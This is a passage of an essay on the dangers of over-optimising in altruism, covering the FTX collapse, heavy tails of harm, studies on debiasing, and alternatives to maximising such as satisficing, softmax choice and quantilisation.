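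Several of these explanations are probably true together: Bankman-Fried was reckless and proud and wouldn't accept his losses, and a theory that treated honesty as optional removed one thing that might have stopped him. FTX is a very clear case of naive optimising if he mainly wanted to do good, but if he mainly wanted status, it is a case of bad aims and teaches us little about over-optimisation. The trial didn't have to settle which motive was stronger, because prosecutors only had to prove that he meant to deceive people.

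Someone who shared Sam Bankman-Fried's stated aims but pursued them less hard would almost certainly have done better. They could have stayed in an ordinary trading job and donated half their salary, or built the same exchange and left customers' deposits alone. In the second case, Alameda might have failed in 2022 and its lenders might have lost money, but FTX's customers would have kept theirs.

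### The other heavy tail

Effective altruists often say that opportunities to do good have a heavy tail, meaning that a few do far more good than the rest. This is their main reason for searching so hard for the best ones. In *Counterproductive Altruism: The Other Heavy Tail* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea argue that effective altruism's appeal depends heavily on the claim that benefits have a heavy tail, and that the usual arguments for this claim also suggest a heavy tail of harm, in which the worst projects may do vastly more damage than ordinary failures.

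People trying to do good are usually advised to choose a large, neglected problem and gain influence over it. If each of these three factors makes a project ten times as important, together they make both its successes and its mistakes a thousand times as important. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* explains that setting back work on an important problem does more harm, one person has more effect on a neglected field, and an influential person's errors matter more. An unpublished novel wastes only its author's time, but a clumsy project can damage a field's reputation or discourage someone better from starting. The article warns that the possible harm can be as large as the possible benefit, or larger.

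A heavy tail of harm also makes experience misleading. Suppose 199 projects in 200 do 2 units of good each, and the other does 1,000 units of harm. The average project then does about 3 units of harm. Yet someone who studies 50 of them has a 78 per cent chance of seeing no disaster, in which case they will conclude that all the projects are worth supporting. Evaluations of past charities could easily miss the worst cases, especially if evaluators mostly study programmes that already seemed promising.

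It doesn't follow that people should avoid extremes. If a project a hundred times as large is just as likely to help, its expected value is a hundred times as large as well. What matters is whether the chance of doing harm rises with the size of the project, as it does in this invented example:

| Size of effect, good or bad | Chance that it is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.9 |
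| 10 | 10% | 8 |
| 100 | 30% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 52% | −40 |

Someone who looks only at the size of the possible benefit will choose the last project, which is the only one that does harm on average. The third project is the best of the four even though it is six times as likely to do harm as the first, so extreme caution would also be a mistake. If research led to changes that cut the last project's chance of harm from 52 to 45 per cent, its expected value would rise to 100. Checking whether a very large project might do harm can therefore be worth more than looking for a larger one.

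Ambition probably raises the chance of harm more in some fields than in others. The 80,000 Hours article describes global health as relatively safe, because it is a large, established field where people can often measure their results. It identifies more danger in new fields with no expert consensus, poor feedback and opponents who could exploit a mistake, and it describes reducing extinction risk as generally riskier. A donor looking for the very best malaria charity therefore has little reason to worry about causing great harm, while someone who wants to reshape a small new field has much more reason to ask what would happen if she were wrong.

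## Does knowing about the error protect against it?

People who have read about the optimiser's curse or Goodhart's law may still do no better than Bob did, because several things have to go right before knowledge of an error can prevent it. Suppose a grant-maker has learned that the project with the highest estimate is usually overrated. She has to remember this while she is looking at her own ranking, accept that it applies to her estimates too, work out what is wrong with the ranking, and give the money to a different project, which may disappoint people she likes. If she has a 70 per cent chance of managing each of these four steps once she has managed the one before, she avoids the error only 24 per cent of the time.

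### Remembering at the right moment

Many professional philosophers already know the examples that psychologists use to reveal biased judgement, which makes them a good group to test. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. In one problem, a disease will probably kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, while another has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read the same outcomes described by how many would die.

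Seventy-nine per cent of the philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32 per cent did when they were described as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent, so the wording influenced the philosophers at least as much as the others. Sixty-two per cent of the philosophers said they already knew about such framing effects, and 13 per cent claimed expertise in them, but neither familiarity nor expertise made a detectable difference.

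Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long, but the wording affected them just as much. The order of two trolley problems also affected participants' ratings. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent gave both cases the same moral rating when they saw the diverted trolley first, and 56 per cent did when they saw it second.

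One objection is that participants could reasonably have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem each person saw. Instead, people who had just seen a similar problem with the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split. Perhaps seeing another description of a choice helps more than being told to imagine one, though these people may just have wanted their two answers to match.

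The participants spent about a minute on each imaginary case, so the experiment is weak evidence about decisions that take months. But it is evidence against the hope that knowing about a bias, together with a general reminder to reflect, will protect a quick judgement, and outside an experiment people usually don't even get the reminder.

### Applying it to oneself

People tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Researchers measure it by describing a bias and asking people how prone they and the average person are to it. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported that people who did better on tests of intelligence and reflective thinking had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots.

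West and his colleagues also measured how far the participants fell for the biases. This was generally unrelated both to their scores on the other tests and to the size of their blind spots, so these people were generally wrong to think they were less biased. Clever people make fewer mistakes in many kinds of work, so they may assume that the same is true of these biases. Someone who is good at building cost-effectiveness models could easily assume this about her own models.

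People do have some awareness of their biases, though. Evans Cameron (2026), in *Thinking About Thinking*, reviewed 108 studies and found that people are rarely completely unaware of how they make decisions. When other researchers gave people a series of tasks that each tend to produce one bias, and then asked how much each bias had influenced them, their answers correlated with the real influence at 0.3 to 0.45. People's reports therefore account for between 9 and 20 per cent of the variation in how biased they were, so someone who relied on this awareness to decide when to correct herself would often be wrong.

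Knowledge of biases can also do harm if people apply it only to others, as Yudkowsky argued in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007). He recalls telling his mother that when experts say they are 99 per cent confident, they are right only about 70 per cent of the time. He quickly warned her to apply this evenly, including to herself, and not just to arguments she disliked, but she replied that it was great and she would use it all the time.

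Yudkowsky's main evidence was an experiment by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who asked people to judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action. People who knew more about politics were better at finding fault with the arguments they disagreed with, and so were more biased. But the experiment measured knowledge of politics, not of biases, so it supports his claim only indirectly.

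Knowing about the error can make a choice worse if the correction is applied selectively. Suppose a grant-maker has overestimated every project by a factor of two, which leaves her ranking correct. She then learns about the optimiser's curse and halves the estimates for a rival's projects but not her own. She will now prefer her own project unless her rival's is more than twice as good. Warnings against over-optimising can be misused in the same way, as when a donor dismisses a comparison as naive maximising because her favourite charity did badly in it.

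### What experience teaches bidders

Experience might teach people to correct an error even if they have never read about it. Auctions are a good test of this, because the winner often suffers from a version of the optimiser's curse. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, asked construction company executives to bid for the right to supply an item. They had worked in the industry for more than 20 years on average, and all but one had many years' experience of preparing bids. The lowest bidder won, and earned the difference between the bid and the true cost.

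Nobody knew the true cost in advance. Each bidder had a private estimate, which in some rounds could be up to $12 too high or too low. Each estimate was unbiased, but the lowest bidder tends to be someone whose estimate was too low. If *c* is a bidder's estimate, ε is the largest possible error and *N* is the number of bidders, then the expected cost for the person with the lowest estimate is

*c* + ε(*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1)

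With four bidders and a largest error of $12, a bidder who adds less than $7.20 to her estimate will lose money on average when she has the lowest estimate and wins.

The executives lost about $1.01 per auction on average, and economics students lost about 37 cents. Both groups would have made a profit of over $5 if everyone had used the best strategy. These losses were small enough to be due to chance, but in each group about two-thirds of the winning bids were too low to break even on average. When the number of bidders rose from four to seven, the executives raised their bids slightly, but not by enough, and their losses grew.

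In 11 of the auctions with seven bidders, Dyer and colleagues also announced the highest estimate any bidder had received. If the executives had been bidding well, this should have lowered the winning bid by $1.60. Instead, the winning bid rose by $2.91, probably because some executives realised that their own estimates were too low. Specific evidence of the error seems to have helped where long experience had not, although 11 auctions is a small sample.

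These executives were successful in their real jobs. Dyer and colleagues think they had learned rules of thumb that depended on detailed knowledge of the construction business, and which they couldn't use in the laboratory. Dyer and Kagel (1996), in *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, add that the industry has ways for contractors to escape the consequences of bidding too low. So the executives may never have learned a general lesson about overoptimistic winners.

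Dyer and colleagues expect the winner's curse to be worst in new markets and those that people enter only occasionally. New altruistic fields resemble both. A funder who has backed vaccination programmes for 20 years may have good instincts about them, but she shouldn't assume those instincts will work on a proposal to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

### Changing the action

People may know about a bias, realise that it is affecting them, and still act on it. Santos and Gendler (2014), in *Knowing is Half the Battle*, use the term "G.I. Joe fallacy" for the belief that knowing about a bias is enough to prevent this. The term comes from a 1980s cartoon that ended each episode by telling children that knowing is half the battle. Santos and Gendler argue that knowing is much less than half the battle for most real decisions. For example, people know that $19.99 is practically the same as $20,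 but it still feels like a much better price. They think behaviour depends more on habits, emotional control and the situations people choose to put themselves in.

Their essay is short and contains no original data. One of its examples is ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. When 23 laboratories tried to reproduce this in a joint project published in 2016, they found almost no effect. Santos later took a more cautious view, writing with Ariella Kristal that knowing about one's biases "does not always" allow one to overcome them (quoted in *The Cognitive Bias Paradox*).

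The price example also shows that someone can make better decisions while still feeling the bias. A price of $19.99 may always feel like a bargain, but a shopper who had already decided to spend no more than $15 can still leave without buying. Similarly, a grant-maker can halve the estimate for a speculative project that still seems wonderful to her. Persistent feelings are therefore a much bigger problem when she has to rely on judgement than when she can follow a calculation or a limit she has already set.

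### Training that worked

Training can reduce some biases, at least for a few months. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which people either watched a 30-minute video about three biases or played a computer game for about an hour. The video explained the biases, gave examples and suggested ways to avoid them. The game put players in situations that tended to produce the biases, then showed them how biased their choices had been and gave them practice problems.

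The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports what you already think) and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. Of the 243 people who completed the laboratory session, 196 also took a test two months later. The knowledge scores, from 0 to 100, measure how well participants could recognise the three biases and tell them apart.

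| Training | Knowledge before | Knowledge straight after | Fall in bias straight after | Fall in bias two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 35 | 69 | 19% | 20% |
| Game | 36 | 59 | 46% | 35% |

The video taught people more about the biases, but the game reduced their bias more. The second experiment, on three other biases, found the same pattern with a smaller difference. This suggests that practice and personal feedback help more than knowledge alone. Weather forecasters also get regular feedback, because they find out the next day whether they were right. Their forecasts of rain are well calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when they give a 70 per cent chance, but they are overconfident about general knowledge.

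Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. Participants in the laboratory also knew the tests were connected with the training, a hint people don't get when they make real decisions.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed the hint. Graduate business students in Paris signed up to play the game from the first experiment, supposedly to improve their managerial decisions. In a separate course, they had to decide whether a racing team should race or withdraw. The story and the possible winnings favoured racing, but anyone who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in cold weather. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Nobody told the students that the case was connected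 to the game, which only some of them had already played.

Among the 290 students, 58.8 per cent of those who had played the game chose to race, compared with 72.2 per cent of those who hadn't. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally described this as a 29 per cent reduction, but the percentages give 19 per cent, the figure now in the journal's abstract. If the difference was entirely due to the training, about one trained student in seven or eight made a better decision because of it, but most still made the wrong one.

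The students chose their own training dates, so keener or more careful students might have played earlier. Those who had played did score slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. The difference in how the two groups handled the case remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores, and when they compared only students who had played within a few days of the case. But they hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* notes that the finding comes from a single field experiment.

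The trained students gave fewer reasons for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but hardly any more reasons against it. They were also no more likely to discuss temperature, the factor that should have decided the matter. So the training may have made students less eager to build a case for what they already wanted to do, without making them better at noticing what they had missed.

Later evidence supports training in general more than it supports this particular result. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The effects were modest even where training worked. Training that covered a range of biases helped most, according to the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025). *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation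 Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) points out that such training is useful in practice only if its effects last and carry over to new situations. None of these experiments tested whether people who learn about over-optimisation go on to choose better projects.

### The warnings before FTX

Effective altruists had been warning each other about naive maximising for years before FTX collapsed in November 2022, so the collapse was the nearest thing to a test, though an accidental one, of whether knowing about the error protects against it. In his talk in Berlin on 20 November 2017, the year Bankman-Fried founded Alameda, Caviola warned that an unreflective effort to do the most good could lead people to disregard important values in their relationships, make bad life choices, harm themselves psychologically and, in the worst case, become fanatics. He expected awareness of these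 dangers to help people develop countermeasures.

Also in 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs many of the movement's conferences, published guiding principles that included integrity. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord told readers not to let the high stakes lead them to abandon their integrity, since one person who did so could damage the whole cause's reputation. Karnofsky published his essay on the perils of maximising in September 2022, two months before the collapse.

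The warnings were clear, but Bankman-Fried, who said he shared the movement's aims, still committed an enormous fraud. Karnofsky's warning came too late to prevent it because, according to evidence at the trial, Bankman-Fried had used customers' money months earlier. We don't know which of the other warnings he had read. If Ellison's testimony is right, he had considered rules against lying and stealing and decided that they had no place in his moral theory.

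One failure is also weak evidence about how well warnings work, because the warnings may have restrained other people. Suppose a movement has ten members with enough money or influence to do great damage, and each would have a 10 per cent chance of doing so without any warnings. The chance of at least one disaster is then 65 per cent. If warnings halve each person's risk, it is still 40 per cent, so a disaster is only about 1.6 times as likely with useless warnings as with warnings that halve the risk. But if warnings cut each person's risk by nine-tenths, the chance of a disaster would be less than 10 per cent. FTX is therefore quite strong evidence against the idea that warnings protect almost completely, but weak evidence about whether they are useful.

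We know more about how the warnings affected people around Bankman-Fried. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he had always felt a little uneasy about him. He had thought Bankman-Fried might cut corners, though not that he would take people's life savings, and said in hindsight that this was perhaps enough reason to be substantially more cautious. MacAskill, who had also written against the idea that good ends justify any means, said after the collapse that he used to think worries about people misusing effective altruism in harmful ways were speculative and unlikely. Both men understood the general danger well but didn't recognise how serious it was in this case.

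Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, pointed out that warnings also mostly influence the people who need them least, because conscientious people take a lecture on integrity to heart and reckless people ignore it. Suppose a group has 90 conscientious people, each with a 1 per cent chance of doing serious harm, and ten reckless people, each with a 20 per cent chance. On average, 2.9 of them would do serious harm. If a warning halves the risk from the conscientious people and doesn't affect the reckless ones, that number falls only to 2.45. The warning may also make some conscientious people too timid to attempt anything ambitious.

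This is a good argument against relying on warnings to reform reckless people, but colleagues, donors and board members hear the warnings too, and they can refuse to cooperate. Ord thinks Bankman-Fried might not have gone through with his plans if everyone he talked to had given him a blank stare. Warnings may therefore do the most good by persuading the people around a reckless person to ask for the accounts.

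### Which errors knowledge can correct

Knowing about the error helps most when it comes from noisy estimates, because its direction is known and shrinkage corrects for it. A grant-maker can discount a speculative project's score without finding out what went wrong in the analysis. She can also build the discount into her spreadsheet, so she doesn't have to remember it when a project excites her. She still has to guess how large the discount should be, but she can act on a rough one.

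People can know that a goal leaves something out without knowing what is missing or how much it matters. The grant-maker may add staff morale to her measure of impact and still overlook the effect on a neighbouring charity. Knowing that a goal is incomplete helps more once other people have made the same mistake and described it, which people entering a new field can't rely on. Someone who has read about altruists burning out, for example, knows to count sleep and friendship.

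Narrowed attention is different again, because people often know what they are neglecting and would look at it if they remembered. An outside reminder can therefore help a lot, if it comes while there is still time to change the plan.

Knowing about the error helps least when the person making the decision stands to gain from it. Suppose people in her position tend to value their plans at 150 when the plans are worth 100. She knows this, and would correct the figure to 100 if she thought she was biased. But because of the same bias, she concludes in eight cases out of ten that her plan is an exception. On average she will still value her plans at 140, and she may trust the figure more because she has checked it for bias.

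### Deciding how much to optimise

Someone who accepts that she can search too hard still has to decide how hard to search. If she tries to optimise this decision too, she has to decide how much effort to put into it, then how much effort to put into deciding that, and so on without end. The economist John Conlisk discussed this regress in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). It is awkward for anyone who says that a proper maximiser would allow for the effort and dangers of calculation, because working out the right allowance takes more calculation.

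In practice, the regress often stops being worth following after a step or two. Suppose a foundation plans to spend 20 hours assessing a grant. Someone who spends an hour asking whether 10 would be enough could save 10 hours. Asking whether that hour should have been 40 minutes could save at most 20 minutes.

That answer works when only time is at stake. With over-optimisation, the wrong amount of search can also spoil the result, so the choice matters more, though it may not have to be very precise. In the earlier toy model of an incomplete goal, where the best level of effort was 0.72, any effort between about 0.65 and 0.78 gives a total within about 0.02 of the best possible one. Larger mistakes matter more, and overshooting is worse than undershooting. Going 0.2 beyond the best level lowers the total by about 0.33, compared with about 0.12 for stopping 0.2 short. Someone pushing towards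 a single target, unsure where the danger begins, would therefore do well to aim a little below her best guess. The opposite may be true of someone comparing charities that differ a hundredfold.

A moderate optimiser faces the regress too, since she also has to decide when an option is good enough, but she doesn't claim to have found the best stopping point. Everyone eventually has to rely on a habit or rule that they didn't calculate. Nobody can prove that such a rule is the best one, but a foundation can check how well it has worked. For example, it could see whether grants it approved after a month's comparison had better results than similar grants it approved after a day's.

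## Ways of optimising less, and what they cost

### Stopping at good enough

The simplest way to optimise less is to set a standard, look at options one at a time and take the first that meets it. This is called satisficing, a term that *When and how to satisfice* (Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin, 2017) traces to the economist Herbert Simon in 1955. The usability website UX Tigers describes a model Simon published in 1956, in which a hungry animal crosses a landscape with scattered patches of food. The animal starts searching when its hunger reaches a certain level, and it survives by eating the first food that is good enough, without ever looking for the best patch.

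Satisficing would have put Alice in a taxi if Bob had thought of taxis first. The skydive would also have got her there within two hours, so the standard alone doesn't rule it out. The earlier example, with one safe option worth 1 and ten worthless speculative ones, shows how much the order matters. Someone who takes the first option with an estimate of at least 1 gets 1 if she looks at the safe option first. She averages 0.49 if the order is random and 0.18 if she looks at the safe option last, which is no better than picking the highest estimate. Satisficing therefore works best for people who start with familiar options.

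She also has to choose the standard, and Hey and colleagues complain that most theories don't explain when to satisfice or how. In *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*, Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess (2025) model someone who tries a new strategy in each period until one meets her standard, and then keeps it. They prove that the best standard is finite but above the average of what is available. Suppose a charity director has 100 months and tries a new project each month, and the projects' monthly results average zero with a standard deviation of 1.

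| Standard | Average monthly result |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 1.43 |
| 1.6 | 1.66 |
| 2.2 | 1.17 |
| 3.0 | 0.21 |

With a standard of 1.6, about one project in 18 is good enough, and the one she keeps brings in about 2 a month. With a standard of 3, she has an 87 per cent chance of never finding a project that meets it. Aiming 0.6 too high loses her about twice as much as aiming 0.6 too low, and Landgren and colleagues find that overshooting is generally the worse mistake. They mention an exception from earlier research, in which uncertainty can be a reason to aim higher if people learn what is available as they search.

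A director who is never satisfied averages zero, the same as one who always keeps her first project. But the never-satisfied director loses out because she spends her time on poor projects, not because searching makes her final choice worse, so the model supports the idea of over-optimisation only indirectly.

People who set their standard by looking at others can easily set it too high. Landgren and colleagues simulated people who compared themselves only with those doing better, and found that anyone who aimed above that group's average never settled. A young altruist who measures herself against the founders of the most successful charities may likewise abandon several good projects.

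Satisficers also suffer a version of the optimiser's curse. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) shows that when people choose an uncertain option because its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold, they tend to overvalue it. Suppose true values and errors both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone takes the first option with an estimate above 2. Options chosen this way have an average estimate of 2.6 but an average true value of 1.3, and fewer than one in five are worth at least 2. Shrinkage helps here too, because it shows that she would need an estimate of 4 before she could expect an option to be worth 2.

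It is unclear whether satisficers are happier than maximisers or make better decisions. According to a review of the research described in LSE Business Review (2018), the answer depends on which scale researchers used to tell the two groups apart.

### Is it wrong to settle for less?

Some philosophers treat satisficing as a moral theory, under which an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough. This fits common sense in some ways. *Satisficing* points out that donating 50 per cent seems obviously better than donating 5 per cent, but most people don't think morality requires giving that much.

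In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) objects that every version of the theory lets people bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose ten people are about to escape from a fire, and five survivors would be a good enough outcome. On the simplest version of the theory, someone who locks a door so that only five get out has done nothing wrong.

Satisficers have tried to exclude such cases. Rogers (2010), in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, gives a qualified defence of a version developed in response to Bradley. Richard Yetter Chappell suggested that morality can demand only limited willpower, but that people must do as much good as they can with the effort they make. This seems to deal with the locked-door case, since leaving the door open takes no effort. Slater replies in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* that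 even this version permits pointlessly worse acts.

Bradley's objection is a serious problem for satisficing as a criterion, but not as a decision procedure. A grant-maker can stop searching when she finds a good project and still believe that funding a better one would be preferable. If she has already found two projects that meet her standard and cost the same, she should fund the better one.

### Most of the good

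Ord prefers scalar consequentialism, which he describes in the interview with 80,000 Hours. It judges acts as better or worse in proportion to the good they do, without dividing them into permissible and wrong ones. In his example of a choice between saving one life, 99 lives and 100 lives, a traditional utilitarian says that saving fewer than 100 is wrong, whereas on the scalar view saving 99 is nearly as good as saving 100. Chappell (2020), in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, argues that the main insights of the maximising, satisficing and scalar views are compatible.

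Rob Wiblin suggested to Ord that people should try to "do most of the good that you can", meaning more than half of it. Ord liked the idea, though he thought it needed better marketing. He advises striving for excellence rather than perfection. A perfectionist assumes there are only a couple of percentage points left to gain and chases those, whereas someone aiming for excellence may notice a way to do ten times better than anyone has before.

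Leaving some capacity unused can be worthwhile even for someone with a single goal. One of Cotton-Barratt's readers pointed out that queues become much longer once a system is more than about 80 per cent busy. In the simplest model, if staff are busy for a share *ρ* of the time, the average wait is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) times the length of an average task. That is four times when staff are 80 per cent busy and 19 times when they are 95 per cent busy. A charity that fills every hour will therefore be slow to respond to an emergency.

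"Most of the good" is a more demanding standard than it sounds. Almost any option meets it if all the options are similar, but the health programmes in Ord's data varied about 10,000-fold in cost-effectiveness. A donor could choose one ten times as good as the median and still do only a tenth of the good she could. She also needs some idea of what the best programmes achieve to tell whether she is doing more than half the good she could.

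### Choosing from a shortlist

Cotton-Barratt suggests finding several pretty good options and then picking the one that feels best. He isn't sure whether this works better than satisficing, because that depends on whether someone's tacit knowledge affects her gut feelings or the order in which she thinks of options. Gut feelings can also be prejudiced, but if every option on her shortlist scores within 10 per cent of the best, she gives up at most 10 per cent of the best score by following them.

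She could also choose at random, with better options more likely to come up. Gavin and Jan, in *We can do better than argmax*, give the example of someone who goes to the best restaurant about 70 per cent of the time, the second best about 20 per cent and the third best about 5 per cent. Their method, softmax, makes each option's chance proportional to

*e*^(score/temperature)

If three projects score 5, 4 and 2 and the temperature is 1, their chances of being chosen are about 70, 26 and 4 per cent. A higher temperature makes the chances more equal. Gavin and Jan recommend starting with a high temperature and lowering it as you learn more.

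The main benefit of picking at random is that people try things they would otherwise ignore. Suppose a charity has 20 years of work ahead and a familiar project worth 5 a year. An untried project is equally likely to be worth 8 a year or nothing, so its expected value is only 4 a year. If the charity always chooses the project with the higher estimate, it never tries the new one and achieves 100 in total. If it tries the new project for one year and then keeps whichever is better, it achieves 127.5 on average. But it could plan that trial without picking at random. If it had only one year, the trial would lower its expected result from 5 to 4.

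Gavin and Jan mainly intend softmax for whole communities. If everyone works on the cause that ranks first, it may run short of mentors and funding, and nobody will find out if the second cause was actually better. People who always follow the latest ranking may also keep switching careers, and Gavin and Jan say some have lost years this way. They think some people should work on the second and third causes even if everyone agrees on the ranking.

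Several readers found this justification too weak. One argued that the optimiser's curse is a reason to expect less from the top cause, not a reason to support the others. Diminishing returns are a better reason to spread out, but this reader thought people often exaggerate them. If work on one problem is ten times as effective as work on another, the first field might have to grow about tenfold before the two were equally good. The reader's rough allocation for people focused on the long-term future was 50 per cent to the top one to three issues, 20 per cent to the next couple, 20 per cent to exploring many others and 10 per cent to other popular causes.

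Another reader pointed out that softmax depends on the units used for the scores. If someone changed the units so that the three projects scored 50, 40 and 20, softmax would choose the first more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The philosopher Michael Plant asked whether the problems with always choosing the top option were just reasons to choose it less naively. Gavin and Jan accept that a perfectly informed and coordinated group could get all the benefits that way, but think real people can't do the calculation well.

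### Picking from the best ordinary options

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilising in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI. She intended it for AI systems whose goals leave out something important, but the mathematics also applies to people. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes the procedure:

1. List possible actions, and weight each one by how likely an ordinary person would be to take it.
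2. Rank them by expected value.
3. Choose at random from the top fraction *q*, using the same weights.

This imitates ordinary behaviour if *q* is 1 and comes close to picking the best-looking action on the list if *q* is very small.

If *q* is 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in ordinary behaviour. So if each action has a hidden cost of zero or more, the expected hidden cost can be at most ten times as large. More generally,

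expected hidden cost ≤ (1/*q*) × expected hidden cost of an ordinary choice

Suppose an ordinary person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, one of which would do 1,000 units of hidden damage. That person does 1 unit of damage on average. If the harmful plan has the highest score, a maximiser does 1,000 units, someone who picks at random from the top 1 per cent does 100 on average, and someone who picks at random from the top 10 per cent does 10.

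*When to use quantilization* explains why Taylor's method is a natural choice. If we limit how much more likely any action can become than it was in ordinary behaviour, no other method within that limit does better on the measured goal.

The guarantee is weak if the ordinary choices on the list already do serious hidden damage, because ten times as much could be terrible. A trader who builds her list from what people do at a reckless firm gets little protection. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilisers perform badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

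A series of choices can weaken the guarantee. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual decisions in a row, and an ordinary person has a 1 per cent chance of making each. The chance of disaster is then one in a million. If someone picks from the top 10 per cent each time, each decision could become ten times as likely, and the chance of disaster could rise to one in a thousand.

Few people could carry out this procedure exactly, but a grant-maker could list the kinds of grant that sensible foundations make and choose from the most promising tenth. This would protect her from bizarre plans better than satisficing would, because a bizarre plan can easily meet a standard but rarely appears on a list of ordinary ones. Bob's list, for example, would not include skydives. One of Gavin and Jan's readers thought effective altruists already behave more like quantilisers than maximisers. Gavin and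 Jan's side replied that this was mostly true, but that some people might still optimise without limit.

### Thinking longer about the purpose

The methods above all accept the goal and limit how hard someone pursues it. Cotton-Barratt's advice to spend 3 to 30 per cent of an activity's time thinking about its purpose is meant to improve the goal first. In his toy calculation, either end of that range gives a result about 10 per cent below the best possible. If that is roughly right, a grant-maker with 40 hours to assess an application could spend between about one and 12 hours thinking about the purpose of the assessment without losing much.

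Reflection works best when someone can say what is missing, as Alice could have. If everyone has overlooked the same thing, long reflection may only make them more confident in an incomplete goal. Cotton-Barratt therefore recommends combining some reflection with some restraint in the search.

### Dividing effort between moral views

Someone unsure which moral theory is right may not be able to settle the question by thinking longer. She could instead divide her money or time between the theories she finds plausible. Plant points out that two standard ways of handling moral uncertainty don't support splitting them this way. One is to act on the theory she thinks most likely to be true, though Ord told 80,000 Hours that most people who have studied the question reject this approach. The other is to score the options under each theory, weight the scores by her confidence in that theory, and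 choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose a donor is 60 per cent confident that only humans matter morally, and 40 per cent confident that animals do too. A pound given to a human charity does 2 units of good on either view. A pound given to an animal charity does 10 units if animals matter and nothing if they don't. If she acts only on the view she finds more likely, she gives everything to the human charity. If she maximises expected value, she gives everything to the animal charity, for an expected 4 units per pound. Splitting her money 60–40 to match her confidence does an expected 2.8 units per pound, 30 per cent less than maximising.

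That loss is real only if a unit of good means the same thing on both views, and nobody knows how to establish that. Dividing the money avoids the comparison and gives each view something. Plant defends such divisions as a kind of bargain between the parts of a person that hold different views. But the result depends on which views are included. A donor who divides her money between five views, two of them nearly identical, may give too much to the concern those two share.

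### What moderation costs when a few options are far better

The case against optimising less is strongest when outcomes have a heavy tail. Suppose one option out of 100 is worth 100 and the others are worth 1 each. A random pick from the top ten is worth (100 + 9 × 1)/10 = 10.9 on average, which is over five times as much as a random pick from all 100 but 89 per cent less than the best option. If the values instead followed a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the best option would be worth about 12.5 and a random pick from the top ten about 11.7, a loss of 6 per cent.

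The searcher doesn't have to be very good at recognising the best option. If she has a chance *s* of finding the best option, worth 100, and otherwise gets one worth 1, her average is 1 + 99*s*, which beats 10.9 if *s* is above 10 per cent. Gavin and Jan concede that always choosing the top option is "much less bad under heavy tails".

One effective altruist made the same point to a critic of maximising, arguing that funding one project in the 99th percentile is probably better than funding two in the 90th. The critic agreed that searching was worthwhile but asked how much it should cost. He thought spending 1 per cent of the movement's money on looking for new causes was obviously right, 10 per cent was justifiable, and 50 per cent was unreasonable. Spending half the budget on research pays off only if it at least doubles what the rest of the money achieves. That was easy when donors knew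 very little, but it is much harder once they have found some excellent charities.

Landgren and colleagues find that the best standard is lower, relative to the average, when rewards are skewed towards a few large successes. This need not contradict the previous point, because those successes also raise the average. In the example with 100 options, the average is 1.99, so a standard of 1.5 is below average but still rules out 99 of them. Landgren and colleagues also simulated only mild skew, so their results provide little evidence about hundredfold differences.

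Picking at random from the top ten options can be better than taking the top one if the top one might be harmful. Suppose the option that seems to be worth 100 has some chance of doing 1,000 units of damage instead. If that chance is above 9 per cent, the option's expected value is less than 1 and any of the others would be better. Random picking still selects the dangerous option a tenth of the time, whereas someone who knew about the danger would rule it out. Randomising is therefore useful mainly against dangers that nobody has included in the estimate.

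### Are altruists too moderate already?

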